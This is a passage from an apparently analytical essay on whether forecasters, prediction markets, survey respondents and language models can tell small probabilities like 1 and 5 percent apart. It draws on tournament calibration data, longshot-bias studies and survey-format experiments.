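Friedman and colleagues write that, according to their supplementary material, the rounding findings are generally consistent across time horizons. The 2015 draft shows how much the lay-ups contribute to the rounding results, but only for the whole probability scale. Rounding to seven equal ranges worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by a median of 9.9 percent. The loss was over 2,300 percent for the lay-ups alone, 7.6 percent without them, and 5.6 percent for forecasts made at least 83 days ahead. For forecasters in general, the loss on those long-range forecasts was 0.7 percent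 and not statistically significant.

Superforecasters' precision therefore still helps after the easiest calls are removed, though by less. But the loss across the whole scale includes forecasts of 20 or 40 percent, so it could persist even if the advantage below 14 percent came entirely from the last two weeks. Neither the draft nor the published article gives the figures for low forecasts made months ahead that would answer this objection.

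Many of the low numbers also probably reflect how little time was left before a question closed. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) explain in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that IARPA looked for hard questions and considered events with a chance below 10 percent or above 90 percent too easy. Forecasts of 1 percent must therefore often have arisen because a question that was once uncertain had nearly resolved. A forecaster can get such numbers right by looking only at the time left, as in the earlier example of governments that fall at a steady rate.

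Many people fail to do this, so it is a skill, but a client deciding which of two unlikely disasters to guard against over the next year needs a different one.

### How finely people divide the scale

When forecasters can choose their own numbers, most stick to round ones. In Friedman and colleagues' data, 49 percent of forecasts were multiples of 10 percent and another 25 percent were multiples of 5. According to the 2015 draft, forecasters were especially willing to use finer numbers close to zero. This makes sense because someone who uses only multiples of 5 can't express a probability between 0 and 5 percent.

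In *Superforecasting* (quoted in Econlib 2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that forecasters who use single percentage points are more accurate than those who use multiples of 5, who are more accurate than those who use multiples of 10. They add that superforecasters lost accuracy when Barbara Mellers rounded their forecasts even to the nearest 5 percent, while ordinary forecasters lost little from much coarser rounding. The research paper that seems to be the source for this passage reports a significant loss for superforecasters from rounding to the nearest 10 percent, but gives no such result for rounding to the nearest 5.

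The disagreement matters less for small probabilities than it seems to. Rounding to the nearest 5 percent turns 1 percent into 0 and leaves 5 percent unchanged, so it widens the gap between them, though it erases the distinction between 1 and 2 percent, or between 3 and 5. The lack of a significant loss from rounding also doesn't show that the extra digits carry no information. If forecasters' errors shrink gradually as they get better, and nobody thinks in a fixed number of probability steps, then fine rounding should make skilled forecasters slightly less accurate, and a test with a few hundred questions could easily fail to detect the difference.

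Friedman and colleagues also estimated, for each person, the smallest number of equal ranges into which one can round the forecasts without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, which makes each range about 9 percentage points wide. Superforecasters may still be able to distinguish smaller differences, because the estimate depends on the amount of data as well as the forecaster. It rises with the number of questions a person answers, partly because smaller losses become detectable. Equal ranges are also a poor way to study small probabilities, since ranges this wide group 1 percent with 5 percent, which is five times as large.

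In the same analysis, Friedman and colleagues found that people who more often avoided multiples of 10 did not have significantly more usable ranges, once they controlled for overall accuracy. A forecast of 3 percent from an unknown forecaster therefore deserves no more trust than a forecast of 5 percent just because 3 is a less round number. An hour of training in probability and answering more questions both predicted more usable ranges, but education and numeracy did not.

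### What happened when people were certain

Rounding tests show whether a low number is more accurate than a rounded one. Another test is to count how often events happened after people said they wouldn't. Moore and colleagues did this with 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years of the Good Judgment Project. The forecasts covered 344 questions, some with three or more possible answers. Moore and colleagues took the outcome that the forecaster considered most likely in each forecast and calculated how often those outcomes occurred.

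On average, forecasters were 65.4 percent sure of their favoured outcome and were right 63.3 percent of the time, a small gap of about 2 percentage points (overconfidence is 3 percent in the paper's summary). This average is very weak evidence of how accurate their extreme forecasts were. Forecasters were completely certain in 7.8 percent of cases, but were right in only 84 percent of those. When they were 95 percent sure, they were right 90 percent of the time.

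At the low end of the scale, outcomes that forecasters had given no chance happened 16 percent of the time, while those they had given a 5 percent chance happened 10 percent of the time. This order is the reverse of what good discrimination would produce. The figures come from the same project whose superforecasters did well in the rounding test.

The forecasts of 0 and 100 percent also account for much of the overall gap. They make up 7.8 percent of all forecasts and have an error of 16 points, so if each forecast counts equally, they contribute about 1.2 of the gap's 2.1 points. A client who deleted them, or treated them as typing errors, would have been left with forecasts much closer to calibrated.

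Forecasts above 95 percent were generally no more accurate than those between 86 and 95 percent, and they were especially inaccurate when made soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues suggest that these forecasters were gambling on a spectacular score. That seems plausible in a tournament with a leaderboard, where a bold early forecast that turns out right earns a nearly perfect Brier score for every day the question stays open. The explanation might not apply to analysts who have nothing to win from a bold forecast.

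Although 7.8 percent of the forecasts is about 39,000, there were only 344 questions. A few surprising events that thousands of people got wrong could account for much of the 16 percent, so the difference between 10 and 16 percent is less secure than the number of forecasts suggests. Forecasters also badly overstated certainty, and this is much harder to attribute to luck because the accuracy curve turned down near 100 percent in all four experimental groups, with and without training and with and without teams.

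Training and teamwork did help elsewhere. Overconfidence was 4.3 points among people who worked alone without training and 0.7 points among trained people in teams. Experience did not help, since forecasters in their third year had about the same calibration as those in their first. This gives little reason to hope that feedback will teach people to use the ends of the scale. A person who answers 65 questions, the average in this sample, will see very few events that happen after a forecast of 1 percent.

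These volunteers still did better than the political specialists whose forecasts Tetlock collected over many years for his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Moore and colleagues describe those specialists as persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field. They note that the specialists had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability and little clear feedback. Government analysts may do better. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were, in Friedman and colleagues' words, "surprisingly well calibrated". Working analysts' probabilities can therefore match events, but good calibration over a whole set of reports is compatible with errors in the probabilities near zero, just as a 2-point gap in the Good Judgment Project was compatible with a 16-point one.

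The best evidence would be a record of superforecasters' own forecasts between 0 and 5 percent, with the number of separate questions at each value and the number of events that happened. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) reports a comparison by Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' forecasts, of those forecasts with the public's on its open website. It covers 108 questions. Even if every question had drawn a forecast of 1 percent, the set would fall just short of the 110 needed to distinguish a rate of 1 percent from one of 5. Most presumably didn't, so the comparison can show who is more accurate overall but can't test the bottom of the scale. Superforecasters may well be able to tell 1 percent from 5 percent, and the tournament results make this more likely, but they don't demonstrate it.

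### Rare changes over decades

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few months away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession.

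Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because change is rare but does happen. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the nuclear questions and 23 percent of the border questions ended in a change. They left out countries such as Iceland, for which the answers were obvious.

People with a professional background in nuclear weapons did much better on the nuclear questions than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Both groups were close to calibrated, but in the Brier decomposition given earlier, the experts' discrimination term was 0.046, twice the others' 0.023. The experts gave higher probabilities to the countries that later tested a weapon, and 23 percent of their forecasts above 50 percent were wrong, compared with 45 percent for the others.

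Expertise made no detectable difference to forecasts about borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference well within the range of chance. Both groups beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders, though only the five-year underestimate was statistically significant.

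The study can't show whether anyone could tell 1 percent from 5 percent, because participants answered on an eleven-point scale, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When they complained that it was too coarse for unlikely events, the researchers told them to round down to zero if the probability was closer to zero than to 0.1. Beliefs of 1 percent and 4 percent both became zero, and 65 percent of all answers were zeros. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and say they should have used a continuous scale.

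The evidence for nuclear expertise is also weaker than its significance level suggests. Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts' lead was significant at p < 0.001, based on 126 combinations of country and time horizon. But each country appears at three horizons, some appear in both years, and only three changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The combinations are not independent, so the effective sample is far smaller than 126. The result is better seen as showing that some experts could pick out the few serious candidates from a list of unlikely ones many years ahead. Sceptics had doubted that anyone could discriminate among unlikely events in this way.

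The 1997 group also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. Nuclear specialists said 5 percent on average for the next 10 years, 11 percent for 25 and 40 percent for 100. These numbers fit together well, because a steady risk of 5 percent per decade comes to 12 percent over 25 years and 40 percent over a century. The other participants' figures of 13, 18 and 42 percent were less consistent, because a steady 13 percent per decade would come to 29 percent over 25 years and 75 percent over a century.

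No nuclear weapon was used in combat by 2022, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. They add that nobody can know whether the true annual risk was 5 percent or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, there would be a 28 percent chance of going 25 years without a nuclear war.

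*False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) answers a more general complaint about forecasting tournaments. It quotes Nassim Taleb and co-authors, who call the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" and argue that assessing extreme risks requires extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest events on record to estimate how often still larger ones will occur. The method suits floods and financial losses, for which there are long series of measured sizes. There is no such series for a country's decision to test a bomb, so a statistician would have to fall back on judgment there too. The reply rejects the choice between training people to estimate probabilities and warning about systemic risk, and this seems right, since one can do both. But the critics have a point about track records, because skill at questions that IARPA picked for being uncertain, and that closed within months,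 is only indirect evidence of skill at rare catastrophes.

### AI forecasters near 0 and 1

Language models now forecast many of the same questions as people. Early models avoided extreme probabilities, so they often overestimated the chances of very unlikely events. This error is less serious if the model still ranks events correctly by likelihood.

Suppose a model reports the average of the true chance and 50 percent. Its forecast will be 25.5 percent for a 1 percent event and 27.5 percent for a 5 percent event. A simple formula can recover the true chances from these numbers, as it can for the forecaster who doubled every probability. Now suppose another model never goes below 5 percent and reports 5 percent for both events. Its Brier score will be far better, but no formula can distinguish the two events from its forecasts. A user who knows only that a model hedges can't tell which of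 these problems it has.

Overall rankings such as ForecastBench don't show whether a model's extreme probabilities carry information. Checking this requires the same test as for people, but the test should be easier to run on a model, which can answer thousands of questions in a day and doesn't get bored by the ones where nothing is likely to happen. A tester can also ask about unlikely events from the start, instead of waiting for uncertain questions to become nearly certain as their deadlines approach.

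However, one model's record may not carry over to its successor. If checking a model's extreme probabilities takes a year of outcomes, users may have moved on to a newer model before the test is finished. Questions that close within weeks would make the test faster, but the results would again concern short-term forecasts, where events are often unlikely largely because there is little time for them to happen.

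## Why unlikely events are overpredicted

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters gave some outcomes no chance at all, and 16 percent of those outcomes happened. That is the opposite of overprediction. Yet most research on judgment reports that people overestimate rare events. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, sum up this research: people give rare events too much probability and very likely events too little, and they avoid numbers close to 0 or 100 percent. (Nassim Taleb calls the overestimation spurious because it ignores the size of rare losses, but that objection concerns decisions rather than frequencies.)

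The two findings are compatible because they come from grouping the data differently. Moore and colleagues grouped forecasts by stated probability and counted how many of the outcomes happened. An analyst can instead group events that are about equally unlikely and average the forecasts for them. That average can be too high even though the lowest forecasts are too low.

Overprediction has several causes, and each produces a different pattern in the data. A client who wants to correct a forecast needs to know which cause is responsible, because the right correction for one cause can worsen the error from another.

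### Errors that do not cancel near zero

Random error alone can produce overprediction. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance, and forecasters misjudge its odds by a factor of five. Half are too low and say 0.2 percent, and half are too high and say 4.8 percent. The average forecast is 2.5 percent, even though the errors balance in odds, because a forecast can be at most 1 percentage point too low but much more than that too high. If the errors are a factor of ten each way, the average is 4.6 percent. If they are a factor of two, it is 1.2 percent.

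Han and Budescu call the overprediction of unlikely events an end-of-scale effect, citing an analysis by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994). When the true value is near 0 or 100 percent, estimates scatter unevenly around it, mostly towards the middle of the scale.

The same noise explains why the lowest forecasts can be too low. Suppose there are also an equal number of events with a 5 percent chance, and forecasters misjudge those by a factor of five too.

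| True chance | Forecast when the odds are five times too low | Forecast when the odds are five times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 20.8% |

These forecasters overpredict on average, since their average forecast is 6.7 percent and the average chance is 3 percent. But the events they call 1.0 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time, and those they call 4.8 percent likely happen 1 percent of the time. Real errors vary in size, so a reversal this clean would be unusual. Still, a client who saw only the overall average and halved every forecast would move the 1.0 percent forecasts even further from the true 5 percent.

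Comparing many people's estimates of the same event can show whether noise is causing the overprediction. If it is, the average will be well above the median, whereas a shared bias would move the median too. The gap caused by noise will shrink as people learn more and their estimates converge.

Noise differs from the uncertainty discussed earlier, where a forecaster unsure of the chance did best to report the mean. That forecast was calibrated because some of the events did have the higher chance. In the noise example, every event in the top row has a 1 percent chance, so the people who say 4.8 percent are overestimating it.

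A related cause is deliberate caution. Han and Budescu report that Baron and colleagues (2014) suggested forecasters confuse their confidence in their own knowledge with how confident the best-informed forecaster would be. People who feel they are missing information then move their forecasts towards 50 percent, and move them further the more they think is missing. Here the median shifts along with the average, and it should shift back once forecasters get the missing information.

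### Who picks the questions

The choice of which unlikely events to ask about can add to the overprediction that noise causes. Suppose the question writer reads the same news as the forecasters, makes the same mistakes, and only asks about events that look at least 2 percent likely. Of the events with a true chance of 1 percent, the writer drops those that look 0.2 percent likely and keeps those that look 4.8 percent likely. The average forecast rises from 2.5 to 4.8 percent, but the events asked about still happen 1 percent of the time.

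Tournaments select questions in a similar way. IARPA considered events below 10 percent too easy, so its questions included an unlikely event only if someone thought the outcome was uncertain when the question was written. A tester can check for this kind of selection by asking about every member of a list, such as every government in a region. Overprediction caused by selection should be much smaller on the full list than on hand-picked questions.

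Dramatic events also seem more common than they are. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people in the United States to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. To give a sense of scale, they told one group that about 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents and another that about 1,000 died by electrocution.

Participants overestimated rare causes of death, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as heart disease. Noise could account for much of this, and so could the reference figure, since the group that started from electrocutions gave lower estimates. But participants also tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as homicide, tornadoes and floods, and to underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Noise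 can't explain this second pattern, because random error would have affected homicide and diabetes alike.

Detecting this bias requires comparing dramatic and undramatic events that are equally rare. The study does not show how large the bias is among practised forecasters, because its participants were laypeople estimating past deaths, and they were not scored for accuracy. They also ranked the causes of death fairly well, so their errors were more in the number of deaths than in the order of the causes.

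### Questions that can resolve early

A question can also inflate forecasts because of when it pays. Hoga and Lehmann examined this with 2,005 yes-or-no events from Metaculus, which they sorted by hand. They classed 775 as fixed-date events, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 were time-varying events that could happen on any day before a deadline, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. (The rest could be ruled out early or were ambiguous.)

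A further analysis covered 202 forecasters who had each forecast at least 40 events of both kinds. When they said 25 percent, 23.2 percent of the fixed-date events happened, but only 17.1 percent of the time-varying ones.

The two kinds of question differ in topic and in who answers them. Elections account for 25 percent of the forecasts on fixed-date events and 3 percent of those on time-varying events. Hoga and Lehmann therefore compared the same forecaster's answers to both kinds of question and weighted the forecasts so that the two groups had a similar mix of topics. The difference remained. For events that happen 30 percent of the time, the average forecaster said 32.9 percent if the date was fixed and 36.4 percent if it was not. For events that happen 70 percent of the time, the figures were 70 and 79 percent. Miscalibration added 0.0023 to the Brier score on fixed-date events and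 about 0.011 on time-varying ones.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of question differ, though probably weaker than the paper's significance levels suggest. On average, about 36 of the 202 forecasters answered each question, and the analysis treats their results as independent even though they depended on the same outcomes. The fixed-date forecasts also look less well calibrated when their average, 38 percent, is compared with the 31 percent of events that happened, though this is a cruder test. For time-varying events, the average forecast was 37 percent, and 26 percent of the events happened.

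Hoga and Lehmann think the cause is impatience. Metaculus awards points as soon as it knows the outcome. On a time-varying question, a forecaster who is right about "yes" may collect the points next week, while one who is right about "no" has to wait for the deadline. Someone who prefers early rewards will therefore care more about scoring well if the event happens, and will do best to state a higher probability than they believe. Write p for the probability the forecaster believes, e for the part of p in which the event happens early, and r for the extra value of an early reward. With the Brier score, the most rewarding forecast is

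(p + er) / (1 + er)

If "yes" always comes early, e equals p, and the formula multiplies the odds by 1 + r. The log score, which Metaculus uses, gives the same result.

This incentive is too weak to move a forecast from 1 percent to 5 percent. If an early reward is worth 10 percent more than a late one, a forecaster who believes 1 percent should say 1.1 percent. For 5 percent to be the best forecast, the early reward would have to be worth 5.2 times as much as the late one.

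Forecasters would have to be very impatient to produce even the gaps observed in the middle of the scale. At a true rate of 70 percent, the odds they gave were about 1.6 times as high on time-varying questions as on fixed-date ones. The median forecast looked only 118 days ahead, so forecasters would have to value points now about 60 percent more than points a few months later. Hoga and Lehmann also suspect that people distort their forecasts less than would be in their interest, which would mean they are even more impatient.

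The rival explanation is an ordinary bias. People may expect change too soon, or forget how many days pass without any. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they cannot separate impatience from a bias that affects only time-varying questions. But they think a bias is implausible because the error seems to reverse when the wording is reversed. For 197 events that could be settled early only by being ruled out, such as Germany winning the 2018 World Cup, forecasts were on the whole too low compared with those for fixed-date events. Impatience would explain this, because only a "no" forecast could be rewarded early.

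A tendency to expect change too soon would also produce this result. A person who expects too many governments to fall early may also expect too many favourites to be eliminated early. Most of the 197 events were competitions, so Hoga and Lehmann could not balance the topics either.

Another of their checks is also inconclusive. When they kept only each person's first forecast on a question, the gap at a true rate of 30 percent was about 3.3 percentage points, and with only the last forecast it was about 1.3. Both impatience and a bias about how soon things happen should matter less as the deadline approaches. An experiment could settle the question by paying some forecasters immediately and others at the deadline. If both groups overpredict equally, impatience isn't the cause. Until someone runs that experiment, an ordinary bias seems at least as likely as impatience.

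None of this shows what happens between 1 and 5 percent. Hoga and Lehmann fitted a straight line to the relation between forecasts and frequencies for each kind of event, and these lines fail near zero. They reach a frequency of zero at a forecast of 4.8 percent for fixed-date events and 4.4 percent for time-varying ones, so events forecast at 1 percent would have a negative frequency. Below about 7 percent, where the lines cross, the time-varying events also come out as slightly more frequent than the fixed-date ones, which reverses the main finding. The calibration curve doesn't depend on these lines and covers forecasts from 1 to 99 percent, but Hoga and Lehmann quote frequencies from it only for forecasts of 25 percent. They conjecture that forecasts of unlikely events are too high on both kinds of question, which would hide any difference between them. This may be right, but the fitted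 lines don't provide evidence for it.

### What cheap contracts pay

Economists have known since the 1940s that bets on unlikely winners lose more money than bets on favourites, a pattern they call the favourite–longshot bias. If a contract that pays $1 costs 5 cents and pays out 3 percent of the time, the price overstates the probability by two percentage points, and buyers lose 40 percent of their money on average.

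Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found a strong bias of this kind on Kalshi. They studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using the final price and, where available, prices up to ten days earlier. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent on average after fees. The fitted line implies that "yes" contracts paid out 8.6 percent of the time when priced at 10 cents and 3.4 percent when priced at 5 cents. This line also fails at the lowest prices, where it gives 1-cent contracts a negative chance of paying out.

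The 5-cent figure implies a loss of only about 30 percent, so the cheapest contracts must have lost much more to bring the average loss above 60 percent. One reason is probably that Kalshi had no price below 1 cent. A contract on a one-in-a-thousand event still cost at least 1 cent, so its buyers would lose at least 90 percent on average even if everyone knew the true chance.

The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades up to March 2026. For purchases below 10 cents, even the direction of the result depends on how they average. An election, for example, is one event but may have a separate contract for each candidate.

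| What gets equal weight | Average return below 10 cents | Payout frequency minus price |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.20 points |
| Each dollar (for returns) or token (for frequency) | −19.3% | −0.23 points |

The contracts in the top row lost money even though they paid out more often than their prices implied. This can happen when contracts with different prices are averaged together. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and pays out 0.5 percent of the time, while another costs 9 cents and pays out 10 percent of the time. The first loses 50 percent on average and the second gains 11 percent, so a buyer who spends the same amount on each loses about 19 percent. But the first price is half a percentage point too high and the second is a full point too low, which makes the prices a quarter of a point too low on average. Losses on longshots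 therefore don't prove that small probabilities are too high on average.

The event row is positive because events with many contracts had worse longshot returns, and counting each event once reduces their influence. The bottom row implies an average price of about 1.2 cents and a payout frequency of about 1.0 percent, which is hardly any overprediction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the return runs from a 47 percent loss to an 8 percent gain.

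The bias is clearer in political contracts. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 46 percent of the money they spent, so these contracts paid out only about half as often as their prices implied.

The bias also depends on how much time is left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated the equation

ln(odds of the event) = a + b × ln(odds implied by the price)

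If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent, so low-priced contracts are overpriced. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract settled and 1.32 when settlement was more than a month away. The table shows the probability that a price of 5 cents would imply at these values of b if a is 0.

| Kalshi contracts | Time left | b | Frequency implied by 5 cents |
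|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Over a month | 1.73 | 0.6% |
| Cryptocurrency | Over a month | 1.36 | 1.8% |
| Sports | 3 to 6 hours | 0.90 | 6.6% |
| Weather | Under an hour | 0.69 | 11.6% |

The same price could thus mean anything from 0.6 to 11.6 percent. These figures are rough because 5 cents is at the edge of the 5 to 95 cent range used for the estimates. Le reports that the results hold for prices from 2 to 98 cents, but that range still excludes contracts at 1 cent, so the equation is a poor guide to 1-cent prices.

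### Fees, tied-up money and mistaken belief

A price can be too high even if nobody is wrong about the probability, most simply because of fees. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan uses a model to show that fees can produce a form of longshot bias even in a market whose prices would otherwise equal the true probabilities. If fees are the whole explanation, the bias should disappear in returns calculated before fees and in markets that charge none.

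Trading fees don't explain the losses on cheap contracts. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, or around 6 percent of the outlay, which is too small to explain a loss of 60 percent. Only traders who accepted someone else's offer paid the fee, but those who posted offers also lost money on cheap contracts. On Polymarket, longshots lost money even in markets without a reported fee, although the loss is not statistically significant when each dollar has equal weight.

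Tied-up money matters more, at least for distant deadlines. To bet against an event priced at 5 cents, a trader puts up 95 cents and gets $1 back if the event doesn't happen. Suppose the event has a 1 percent chance, the deadline is a year away and money earns 4 percent elsewhere. The trader expects to get back 99 cents, which is worth about 95.2 cents today, so betting against the event is worthwhile only if its price is above 4.8 cents. Buyers who know the true chance won't pay more than 1 cent, but if others push the price up to 4.8 cents, no one gains by pushing it back down.

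With ten days left, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.1 cents. Overpricing caused by tied-up money should grow with the time remaining and almost vanish near closing. Bürgi and colleagues cite Page and Clemen (2013), who found this pattern on InTrade, an earlier prediction market, and attributed it to tied-up money. Le's rising values of b also fit this pattern. But the Kalshi losses occurred within ten days of closing, including at the final price, where interest is negligible.

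Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested in another way whether tied-up money causes the bias. For some events with several possible winners, Polymarket lets traders use the same dollar to back bets against more than one of them. If tied-up money caused the bias, longshot bets on these events should lose less than those on other events. Instead, they lost 26 percent of the money spent, compared with 10 percent on other events. Because the comparison is between different events, it doesn't show that the rule increases losses, but it doesn't support the explanation either.

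What remains is mistaken belief or a taste for gambling. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of Kalshi in which traders disagree and their average belief is

true chance + β × (50% − true chance)

The model fitted the observed returns only when β was between about 0.06 and 0.12. If β were zero, traders who post offers should have made their highest returns on cheap contracts, but they lost money on them. The authors call the required bias modest, and it is for most of the probability scale, but it is large for very unlikely events. With their preferred value of 0.09, traders believe on average that a 1 percent event has a 5.4 percent chance and that a 5 percent event has a 9.1 percent chance. They would still rank the two events correctly, but they would think the second was less than twice as likely as the first, when it is five times as likely.

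In the model, people trade only to make money. But a buyer who pays 5 cents for a 2 percent chance may know the chance is 2 percent and enjoy the gamble, as people enjoy lottery tickets. Some traders do seem to like longshots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the 10 percent of accounts that had most favored longshots in the past made 27 percent of the next month's longshot purchases. These accounts lost about as much per dollar as everyone else, so the losses don't come from a small group with especially poor judgment. A researcher could separate belief from taste by asking the same traders for probabilities and scoring their answers, which removes the appeal of a big payout. Without such evidence, market prices only weakly support the claim that people overestimate the chances of unlikely events.

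Not every market has the bias. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Berg and Rietz that found none in the Iowa Electronic Markets.

### When rare events happen more often than people say

Forecasters also underpredict unlikely events, often enough that halving every small probability to correct for overprediction would be dangerous.

Le estimated that in the last hour of Kalshi's weather contracts, a price of 5 cents corresponded to a frequency of about 12 percent, so unlikely outcomes were underpriced. Traders seem to have become too sure of the day's temperature before the final reading. But Bürgi and colleagues found the usual longshot bias in Kalshi's climate and weather contracts, in a sample that left out markets open for less than a day. On Polymarket, weather longshots lost 25 percent when each contract was weighted equally, but gained 25 percent when each dollar was. *Time-Varying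 Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that the large calibration errors in this category do not by themselves show which end of the price scale is wrong, or when. Discounting low prices could therefore move estimates in the wrong direction, even if the discount were applied only to weather contracts.

Polymarket buyers who paid 90 cents or more for sports contracts lost 0.23 percent on average, with each contract weighted equally. The loss is small but statistically significant, which suggests that upsets happened slightly more often than the prices implied.

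If Hoga and Lehmann's 197 events are typical, forecasts also tend to be too low on questions that can be ruled out early. In Tetlock's long-range study, forecasts were too low for border changes and too high for the spread of nuclear weapons, though both were rare.

Discounting every forecast of an unlikely event can lead to expensive mistakes. In the earlier example of a $20 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss, a client who halves a correct forecast of 3 percent will turn the safeguard down, accepting an expected loss of $30 million to save $20 million. Discounting also makes forecasts that are already too low less accurate. The Good Judgment Project's 5 percent forecasts were too low by a factor of two, and halving them would have made them too low by a factor of four.

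## How to ask for a small probability

The wording of a question can change people's estimates of a small probability more than any of the biases described so far. The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of several disasters. Their median was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

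The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a different question. It first showed people ten events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
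|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

The follow-up changed the response format and added the examples, so the comparison can't show which change moved the answers. People may also have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. An experiment could separate the effects of format and examples by having two groups answer in percentages and two answer as "1 in X", with only one group in each format seeing the examples.

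Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes another survey that left out the lowest examples. Several people chose the lowest number still on the list. The medians in the table also lie just below the chance of a newborn becoming president, as one would expect if many people meant that the event was rarer than the rarest examples they had been shown.

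One thing barely changed. AI accounted for 40 percent of the total risk in the first set of medians and 50 percent in the second. People seem to have had a fairly stable view of how large one risk was relative to the other, and almost no view of how large either was. (Medians of different questions needn't come from the same people, and answers that crowd around the lowest example will look similar anyway, so this is only suggestive.)

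### Which answer is the belief

Karger suggests that people who picked the lowest number available may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. He also recalls that an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI causes human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15 percent.

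Someone who gives a number just to mean "unlikely" will pick one that looks unlikely on the scale provided, rather than one that reflects a belief about how often such things happen. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, that might be 2 or 15 percent, and on a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million, it might be 1 in 30 million.

The low answer is a very strong claim, though it may look like the considered one because people gave it after seeing real risks. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 1 in 15 million comes to about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, which by the rule of three only puts the yearly risk below about 1 in 100,000. Even that bound is too tight, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. An argument about how extinction would have to happen could still support the lower number, but few respondents can have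 had one in mind. The 5 percent answer, which comes to about 1 in 1,500 per year, needs an argument too.

Observing people's behavior instead of asking them for a probability doesn't solve the problem, because behavior and stated beliefs can point in opposite directions. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that people usually overestimate the probability of rare events but give those events too little weight when making repeated choices. In a field study of suicide bombings, people believed just after an attack that the risk had gone down, yet they behaved more cautiously than before.

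Most of the public probably had no number in mind before the survey. Averaging the two answers doesn't recover one, because the result depends almost entirely on the choice of average. The arithmetic mean of 5 percent and 1 in 15 million is 2.5 percent, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000.

Experienced forecasters should be less susceptible to the effect. Superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds, and many of the tournament's experts had settled on a number beforehand. But the experts may have formed those numbers in conversations where everyone used percentages, in which case the format had already influenced their answers before the tournament began. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the examples on either group. Even an eighth of the public's shift, measured in powers of ten, would be enough to turn 5 percent into 1 percent.

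### Percentages

Most surveys ask for a percentage, and their instructions seldom help with small ones. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explains what 0, 50 and 100 percent mean, and that numbers below 50 are for events more likely not to happen. It defines 0 percent as certainty that something will never occur, so a person who thinks an event almost certainly won't happen must choose a number above zero, and gets no guidance on whether that should be 1 percent or 0.001 percent.

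The easiest small probability to choose is 1 percent. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimates from a US poll on extinction from AI that the most common answer is around 1 percent and that 13 percent of the population would choose exactly zero. People who believe the chance is 1 in 80 and people who believe it is 1 in a million may both answer 1 percent. If the form accepts only whole numbers, an analyst can't separate them afterwards.

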